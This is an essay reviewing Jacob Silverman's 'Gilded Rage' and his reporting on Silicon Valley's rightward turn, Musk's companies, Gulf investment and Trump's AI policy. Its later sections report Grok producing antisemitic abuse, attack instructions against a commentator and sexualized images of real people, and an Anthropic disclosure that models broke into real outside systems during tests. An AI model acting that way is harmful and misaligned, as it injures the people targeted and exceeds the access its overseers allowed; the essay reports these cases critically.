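Taxes were a large part of why tech billionaires moved right. Biden had proposed a minimum tax on the wealthiest households that would count unrealized gains, which are increases in the value of assets the owner has not sold. A founder whose shares soared could owe tax before selling any, and might have to sell part of the company to pay. Congress never passed the proposal. Tech billionaires also objected to the SEC's lawsuits against crypto companies, saying the companies had no clear rules to follow. Andreessen later said Biden officials had told him that the government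 would let a few large companies control AI, and that there was no point in funding startups.

Tech billionaires also complained about the Federal Trade Commission under Lina Khan. Silverman thinks Khan's ideas about competition could have helped the industry as a whole, though not its most powerful companies. That may be right for a startup trying to compete with Google, but less so for the startup's investors, who often make their money when a company like Google buys it.

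Sacks gives a different account in Torenberg's interview *David Sacks' Intellectual Journey*, where he discusses the rise of what he calls tech censorship in an industry that used to be a haven for free expression.

Andreessen set out the broader theory behind the complaints about Biden in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Since populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, he concludes that it must come from technology. In his view, growth pays for nearly everything else people want, so a rule that slows invention makes everyone poorer, including people who never learn what they missed. One of his examples is nuclear power, which the United States could have built far more of. He also argues that slowing AI will cause deaths it could have prevented.

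The victims of a dangerous drug are usually easier to see than the people who die waiting for a good one, so regulators have an incentive to be too cautious. But that doesn't show that any particular rule does more harm than good, and the manifesto spends little time on particular rules.

Silverman answers that these men do not act on their own theory. Andreessen told the country in 2020 that it was "time to build" and then invested heavily in crypto. Krugman added that none of them seemed to have been involved in solar power or batteries, but Musk's company Tesla makes both. The charge of hypocrisy also doesn't refute the theory, because regulation could be holding back useful technology even if Andreessen had never built anything.

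### Did the turn begin before Biden?

Some of the billionaires were on the right long before their disputes with Khan and the SEC. Thiel and Sacks were conservatives in 1995, and Thiel backed Trump in 2016. The recalls also count against the founders' explanation that Khan and the SEC drove them right, since the recalls were about crime and schools and had nothing to do with either.

Tech leaders did not move right as a group before Biden's presidency. Compact reports that 80 percent of tech chief executives donated to Clinton's side in 2016, and that the industry's employees gave her $60 for every dollar they gave Trump. In a 2017 survey of 600 tech elites, only 8 percent had voted for Trump. Thiel was an exception in those years, so his early views are poor evidence of why the others later moved right.

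Andreessen's account complicates the claim that Biden caused the break. In a January 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, he dated the trouble to Obama's second term, when, he said, angry young graduates began arriving at technology companies. He still supported Clinton after that. So his discontent predates Biden's presidency, as Silverman says, but something more changed his vote, and the Biden policies he complains about are a reasonable candidate.

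Silverman points out that the industry prospered under Biden. The largest companies did very well, but venture capitalists had a harder time because fewer startups were going public or finding buyers. Higher interest rates were a major reason, and Silverman says that Biden's administration took the blame for them. This is probably the best explanation for Andreessen and Horowitz's anger.

### Conviction, self-interest and numbers

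Silverman told the Phoenix Project that "a blend" of ideology and self-interest moved these men. The mix varies from man to man. *How Silicon Valley Lost Its Way* (Nowicki, 2025) compares what several executives once said about Trump with their behavior at a White House dinner in September 2025. At least two of them could have attended out of self-interest, without changing their views. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called the January 6 attack on the Capitol disgraceful. At the dinner he promised at least $600 billion of investment and then, near a live microphone, told Trump he had not been sure "what number you wanted to go with". Google's Sundar Pichai had called the attack the antithesis of democracy, and his company had just avoided a breakup in an antitrust case.

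Musk's shift is harder to explain by money alone. He spent nearly $300 million helping to elect Trump, who opposed electric vehicles, as Walker (2026) points out in *The shifting politics of Big Tech*, and he fell out with Trump within months. But his rocket company, SpaceX, depends on government contracts. The evidence is also mixed for Sacks, who became Trump's adviser on AI and crypto. According to Fortune (2025), a New York Times investigation concluded that he had positioned himself to profit from the job, which he denies. Even if he does profit, he may also believe in the policies, as his politics are much older than the job.

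The subtitle of *Gilded Rage*, "the Radicalization of Silicon Valley", is too broad. When he speaks, Silverman describes only "a few dozen" mostly white men who know each other, invest in the same companies and radicalized one another in private group chats. Durán also writes of a "small circle", according to Mosley (2026) in *'The Nerd Reich' tracks the 'unmasking of Silicon Valley's true politics'*. In July 2024, Confino reported in *A post about Kamala Harris pushed a long-simmering feud between tech execs* that the industry's leaders were quarreling openly over the election. Hundreds of venture capitalists signed a pledge to vote for Harris.

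A few dozen men can still matter a great deal if they are rich enough. Silverman's best example is JD Vance, who worked for Thiel and became a venture capitalist with his help. Tech donors pressed Trump to choose Vance as his running mate, including at a dinner at Sacks's house in San Francisco.

### Is it fascism?

Silverman defends the title of New Money Review's podcast *The rise of techno-fascism* (2025). When the top of the corporate world merges with the executive branch, he says, "I think that’s corporatism or fascism."

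The historian Robert Paxton gives a widely used definition of fascism in *The Anatomy of Fascism* (2004). He describes fascists as obsessed with their community's decline and victimhood. In his account, their mass party of nationalist militants works uneasily with traditional elites, gives up democratic liberties and uses violence to cleanse the nation and expand it. Silverman's test covers only the part about elites. Plenty of corrupt governments have merged with big business without a mass party or a program of violence, and "oligarchy" describes them well enough. The term "corporatism" doesn't help his case, because in Mussolini's Italy it meant organizing employers and workers by industry under state control, not letting companies run the government.

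There is a more serious case for calling Trump's movement fascist. Paxton resisted the word until the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, then accepted it because of the violence of Trump's followers. But that violence is weak evidence about venture capitalists. Silverman more often calls the tech right "authoritarian", which fits his evidence better.

### Reviews

Most reviewers liked *Gilded Rage*. Publishers Weekly called it "incisive" and found the San Francisco chapters the most fascinating. The Bulwark's *Why Our Tech Overlords Took a Hard Right Turn* praised the book's attempt to explain the rightward turn and not just recount it. On the book's Barnes & Noble page, the publisher quotes the Financial Times ("lively and provocative") and Bloomberg, which found the case convincing.

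Walker, writing for the London School of Economics, praised the book as thorough and objective, despite what he called its left/liberal perspective. He also asked why anyone should expect Silicon Valley to be liberal, and recalled that several Google employees sued the company in 2018 for alleged bias against conservatives, men, and white and Asian workers. Silverman told Krugman he doesn't think left-wing ideas had a major effect on tech. The employees who sued would disagree, and the book would be stronger if Silverman had taken them more seriously.

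Full Stop's reviewer thought some chapters read like separate vignettes, and wanted less about Musk and Twitter and more about Zuckerberg and Amazon's Jeff Bezos. The harshest criticism comes from the Book Marks reviewer who complained about dark money. That reviewer calls the book "a dogged work of reporting" but says Silverman jumps from one man to the next and interrupts himself to moralize. The reviewer also thinks Silverman is too far removed from his subjects, since public records can reveal only so much. In the reviewer's view, the important revelations will have to come from someone with access to these men.

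That is a fair worry about a book that depends so much on motives. Silverman can answer that Sacks refused to talk to him. He can also say that these men are "all content creators now," as he told Krugman, and constantly explain themselves in public on their own podcasts and on X.

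## Artificial intelligence, Elon Musk and Gulf money

Silverman obtained one of his most useful documents about Elon Musk, a list of X's owners, from a lawsuit over unpaid arbitration fees. In 2022 Musk bought Twitter, which he later renamed X, for $44 billion, took it private and laid off roughly three-quarters of its staff (Fortune, 2024). Former employees then sued to make the company pay for arbitrating their disputes with it. X had to give the court the list of its owners, and in July 2024 Silverman asked the judge to make it public.

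### Who owns X

X had to make the disclosure because it had moved the case from a state court to a federal one, whose rules require each side to name anyone with a financial interest in the case. This helps judges spot their own conflicts of interest. X at first named only its parent company. When the judge ordered a fuller answer, X filed the shareholders' names under seal, so the employees' lawyers could read them but the public could not.

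Lawyers from the nonprofit Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press represented Silverman for free. According to the Reporters Committee's *Anoke v. X Corp*, he argued that a platform's owners may influence what it publishes and how it treats users' privacy. X replied that he had acted too late, that its investors expected privacy, and that competitors could exploit the names.

Judge Susan Illston ruled for Silverman that August, but on narrower grounds than his. In her *Order Granting Motion to Intervene and Unseal Corporate Disclosure Statement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), she wrote that X had offered "little more than conjecture" about any harm. She added that X had chosen federal court and accepted its rules, and that the public has its own interest in checking judges for conflicts. She did not rule that a social network's owners must always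 be public. X appealed and lost in August 2025 because the list was by then widely available online.

The list had nearly 100 names, including Twitter's founder Jack Dorsey, the Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal, the rapper Sean Combs, Binance and Andreessen's venture firm, according to the Reporters Committee's *Tech journalist, represented by RCFP attorneys, forces disclosure of X Corp.’s investors*. Silverman was surprised not to find Musk's friend David Sacks. Some of the names were already known. The list gave no amounts, so readers could not tell token investors from those with billions at stake, and Silverman had to get the size of the important stakes from other reporting.

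### What Musk's companies sell each other

He used the list in *Elon Musk's AI Grift* (Silverman, 2025), an essay for The Nation. It begins with Musk's announcement on March 28, 2025, that his AI company, xAI, had acquired X. X's shareholders received shares in the combined company and no cash. Musk, who controlled both companies, valued the combined company at $113 billion, with xAI worth $80 billion and X worth $33 billion after subtracting its debt.

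X's advertising business had never recovered from Musk's takeover, and the merger gave its unhappy investors a stake in a fast-rising AI startup instead. Silverman calls this a bailout and compares it with Tesla's 2016 purchase of SolarCity, a struggling solar company that Musk's cousins had founded.

X already owned 10 percent of xAI, so xAI was buying one of its own shareholders. xAI paid X for users' posts, which it used to train its chatbot, Grok, and it reportedly spent some of its investors' money on X's bills. It also paid Tesla $230 million for 168 Megapacks, the industrial batteries that help power its data center. In July 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that SpaceX would invest $2 billion in xAI. Silverman refers to this network of deals, shared investors and shared staff by a common nickname, the "Muskonomy".

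A sale between two Musk companies counts as revenue for the seller, so money that an investor puts into one can make another look healthier. The goods were real and useful, since posts help train a chatbot and a data center needs power. But outsiders cannot tell whether the price is fair when one man runs both businesses, and private companies do not have to publish their accounts. That supports Silverman's complaint about accountability, but not quite the word "grift", since he doesn't show that Musk deceived the investors, many of whom owned shares in several Musk companies.

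Musk justified the merger by saying that the two companies' futures were intertwined and that he was combining their data, models, computing power, distribution and staff. Silverman's own evidence makes this believable, since Grok was already trained on X's posts and reached people through X. The merger could have both made commercial sense and rescued X's investors.

### Saudi money and the Twitter spies

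Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund had an $800 million stake in xAI by the summer of 2025. Prince Alwaleed, already one of Twitter's largest shareholders, kept a $1.9 billion stake when Musk took the company private.

Silverman finds this alarming because the Saudi government had already spied on Twitter. During Barack Obama's second term, an aide to Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince, ran a ring of agents at the company's San Francisco headquarters. In 2015 the FBI warned Twitter that it employed a spy. The company confronted the employee, Ali Alzabarah, who had been passing user data to the Saudis, and he fled to Saudi Arabia, where he took a job at the prince's foundation. A second agent, Ahmad Abouammo, had left for Amazon and was later convicted in the United States. The spies helped unmask thousands of Saudis who had criticized or mocked their rulers, and some people went to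 prison for decades.

All of this happened before Musk owned the company. Silverman's evidence about the years since is weaker. He infers from recent arrests that the Saudi government can apparently still unmask X users, but police can also identify an anonymous writer through informants, phone records or spyware. He cites a Washington Post report that investors who put more than $250 million into Musk's takeover would get extra access to company information. He acknowledges that nobody has explained what that meant, and large investors usually want financial reports rather than users' names. He also says the merger with xAI helped to launder responsibility for the spying, but X inherited the lawsuits that Saudi exiles had brought against Twitter.

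Silverman's main conclusion is that Musk's investors want access to one of the most influential men in the world, much as buyers of World Liberty Financial's tokens want access to Trump. He argues that they can't all be after steady profits, because they have also funded ventures like the Boring Company, whose high-speed tunnels have come to almost nothing.

The comparison is loose because a share in xAI, unlike a World Liberty token, is a claim on a company that could be worth a great deal. Early investors in Tesla and SpaceX made fortunes, and venture investors expect most of their bets to fail, so it is not strange for them to back a bad tunnel company as well as a good rocket company. Prince Alwaleed is a particularly poor example of someone buying access to Musk, because he already owned a large stake in Twitter before the takeover, which he at first criticized.

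Saudi Arabia also has its own reasons to invest in AI. Soliman (2025), in *Saudi Arabia's AI ambition, and what it means for the United States*, describes the launch of a Saudi AI company, Humain, as a pivot by a kingdom long known for oil. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, told a US–Saudi business forum that he saw an opportunity to combine Saudi energy with American technology, according to Fortune (2025). By Silverman's figures, the Saudi state has promised at least $40 billion for AI. The xAI stake equals 2 percent of that, so it looks more like one of many AI investments than an attempt to buy Musk's friendship.

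Even so, the Saudis have mixed business with diplomacy. They announced Humain the day before Trump landed in Riyadh in May 2025. That November, the crown prince came to Washington for a White House dinner and the business forum where Musk predicted that AI would make work optional and end poverty. *The Grim Spectacle of Trump's Gaudy Saudi Summit* (Silverman, 2025) reports that Trump ended the week by naming Saudi Arabia a "major non-NATO ally", eligible for F-35 warplanes. This is better evidence that Gulf money buys goodwill in Washington than that it gets anything from Musk.

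### The SpaceX merger

In February 2026 Musk merged xAI into SpaceX. Silverman attacked the deal within days in *Why Elon Musk’s Latest Mega Merger Is Little More than Vaporware* (Silverman, 2026).

The merger valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, up from $800 billion in December, less than two months earlier. SpaceX paid by issuing $250 billion of new shares to xAI's owners, who received a fifth of the combined company. Silverman stresses that this diluted SpaceX's existing shareholders. Someone who had owned 1 percent of SpaceX now owned 0.8 percent of a larger company. If xAI was worth $250 billion, that person lost nothing, because 0.8 percent of $1.25 trillion is $10 billion, the same as 1 percent of $1 trillion. If xAI was worth nothing, the holding fell to $8 billion. So the dilution hurt shareholders only if SpaceX overpaid, and those who also owned xAI got some of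 any overpayment back.

Silverman has reason to think it did. xAI was reportedly spending $1 billion a month, so the $20 billion it raised in January would last less than two years.

Musk says the future he wants requires a single company that builds rockets, runs data centers and develops AI. He plans to put data centers in orbit, where they would have plenty of sunlight and supposedly fewer restrictions than on the ground. SpaceX says it will launch a million satellites, and Musk expects to begin within two or three years. Silverman objects that nobody has built the hardware, that it would wear out every five years and that launch costs would have to fall enormously. Replacing a million satellites that often would mean launching about 550 a day, so the full plan looks very remote. A much smaller version might work, and Jeff Bezos, who owns a rival rocket company, also likes the idea.

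Silverman expected the merger to postpone a reckoning, as he thought Musk intended, and he noted forecasts that SpaceX would raise at least $50 billion in a public share offering that summer. A public offering is a harder test than a merger between Musk's own companies, because the seller has to publish audited accounts and persuade outside investors to pay its price. But a successful offering shows only that buyers believe in the plan. Silverman's claim that the whole machine will fall apart "one day" is hard to test because he gives no date.

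In the same month as the merger, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, two of the researchers who founded xAI with Musk, announced that they were leaving. Others had already left. The departures are a bad sign for a company whose value depends so much on its researchers, but they are weaker evidence about Musk's finances, because AI researchers change jobs often.

### AGI as a religion

AI companies say they are racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. In the 2025 essay, Silverman calls this a "plainly religious belief system". He cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who said that the world would miss its climate goals anyway and that AGI could solve the problem. This reasoning can justify almost any use of money and energy now. Silverman treats arguments about alignment, the problem of making AI follow human values,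 as disputes between sects of the same faith. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push* (2026), the journalist Karen Hao similarly says that AGI is not a scientifically grounded concept.

The comparison fits Schmidt's remark well, but a belief held for religious reasons can still be right, so it matters what the technology can do. Silverman was doubtful, and mocked Musk for predicting that Grok would discover "new physics" within two years. He also told Krugman about Travis Kalanick, the former head of Uber, who thought he was approaching the limits of quantum physics by chatting with a bot. Krugman replied by citing a recent claim that an AI model had solved open mathematical problems. The model had only found obscure papers that already contained the solutions.

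Those doubts were reasonable in 2025, but they are now out of date. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. Live Science covered it in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). A mathematician disputes the credit, but a computer has checked the proof. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results.

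These results do not show that Musk was right about Grok, since the best-known ones came from xAI's rivals. They also do not settle whether there is an "AI bubble", as Silverman told WhoWhatWhy there is, because a technology can work and still lose its investors a lot of money.

Silverman also wrote that AI shows "a startling unreliability" from day to day. That is still partly true. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got at least 96 percent right on a single try, but averaged only 86 percent when they had to answer correctly every time, including on close variants of a question.

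### Grok and the problem of control

Silverman worries more about how AI's owners use it now than about what it might become. He says it has been crucial to Trump's deportations and helps foreign dictatorships track dissidents and write propaganda. He also says Musk's government cost-cutting project, DOGE, used it to choose which regulations to cut and to assess federal employees. He criticizes its use of water and energy, its likely harm to literacy, and employers' use of it to replace workers or weaken their autonomy. He mostly asserts these harms without demonstrating them, but he is more specific about xAI's first supercomputer, which he says polluted a mostly Black neighborhood in Memphis.

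Silverman's strongest example is Grok. In May 2025 it began mentioning "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, which xAI blamed on an unauthorized change. On July 4 Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. Four days later it was calling itself MechaHitler and producing antisemitic abuse. It also gave one user step-by-step instructions for finding and attacking the commentator Will Stancil. xAI switched it off, apologized and blamed errant instructions, without naming anyone responsible. A researcher then found that Grok searched Musk's posts for political guidance. Its standing instructions were also not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them.

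Musk released the next version, Grok 4, within days. A researcher at Anthropic, a rival AI company, said it was reckless of xAI not to have published any documentation of its safety testing. Less than a week after the MechaHitler episode, the Defense Department announced AI contracts with xAI and three competitors.

Silverman concludes that Grok did not need superintelligence to go rogue. But the episode does not fit easily with a theory that blames only the owner. Musk wanted an "anti-woke" chatbot, though probably not one that praised Hitler, since his company took it offline. He had nearly complete control over the model and still could not predict how it would behave. That is an alignment problem, the kind Silverman dismisses as a quarrel between sects. Silverman also relies on safety researchers' standards when he faults xAI for ignoring those standards.

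The scandal over Grok's images fits his theory better. *Grok, 'Censorship,' & the Collapse of Accountability* (DiResta and Szóka, 2026) explains that in December 2025 users began uploading photographs of real people and asking Grok to undress them or put them in transparent bikinis. Grok's images were far more explicit than those of the average publicly available AI model. *How Elon Musk Turned Grok Into a Pedo Chatbot* (Silverman, 2026) cites one researcher's count of more than 6,600 sexualized images an hour and says that many were of young girls. French prosecutors later raided X's Paris office. Other companies had put stronger limits on similar technology, so this looks like a choice by xAI rather than a failure nobody knew how to prevent.

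Many AI safety researchers think capable systems are dangerous whoever owns them. One of them, David Krueger, told Democracy Now! that AI is advancing faster than people's ability to supervise it, and said, "We just don’t know how to build it safely." If he is right, a more responsible owner than Musk would not be enough to make these systems safe.

Recent evidence supports Krueger. Anthropic, one of whose researchers had criticized xAI, disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its models had broken into real outside systems during four security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted signs that the systems were real. Silverman could reply that the public knows about this because Anthropic published it, and that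 a less accountable owner might have kept quiet. That is a good reason to care about who owns AI companies, but it does not answer Krueger's argument.

### Trump's AI policy

Silverman appeared on Democracy Now! on September 24, 2026, to discuss the tech right's influence on Trump's AI policy. Two days earlier, Trump had told the United Nations that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in", and rejected any global scheme to control it. Trump has also called warnings about AI risk a hoax, according to *A Radicalized Right-Wing Silicon Valley Is Shaping Trump’s AI Policies* (Goodman, 2026). Sacks had left his White House post in March but stayed on as co-chair of the president's council of science advisers.

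Silverman said Sacks and Thiel were shaping the administration's approach. He said many tech billionaires were angry that they lacked "free rein to enact the world they want", including in AI. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026), an Axios article named after the podcast Sacks co-hosts, calls the alliance between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley remarkably durable.

The day after Trump's speech, however, the heads of AI companies asked world leaders at the UN for some kind of international regulation. Their request may be self-interested, since companies sometimes ask for rules that suit them. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that tech billionaires in general want no limits on AI, and it fits Silverman's narrower claim about a few dozen men much better.

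In his essays on Musk and his 2025 interviews, Silverman doesn't estimate the risk that AI could cause human extinction. He comes closest in *Elon Musk's AI Grift*, where he jokes that AGI will fix everything unless it kills everyone "in a Skynet-style meltdown", a reference to the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. He also doesn't propose a specific AI law in these essays and interviews, and he has offered no plan for AI comparable to the digital bill of rights in *Terms of Service*. He told WhoWhatWhy that Democrats should campaign on corruption, the rule of law, inequality and the rights of workers and consumers, and he doubted that a direct fight with the tech industry would help them.
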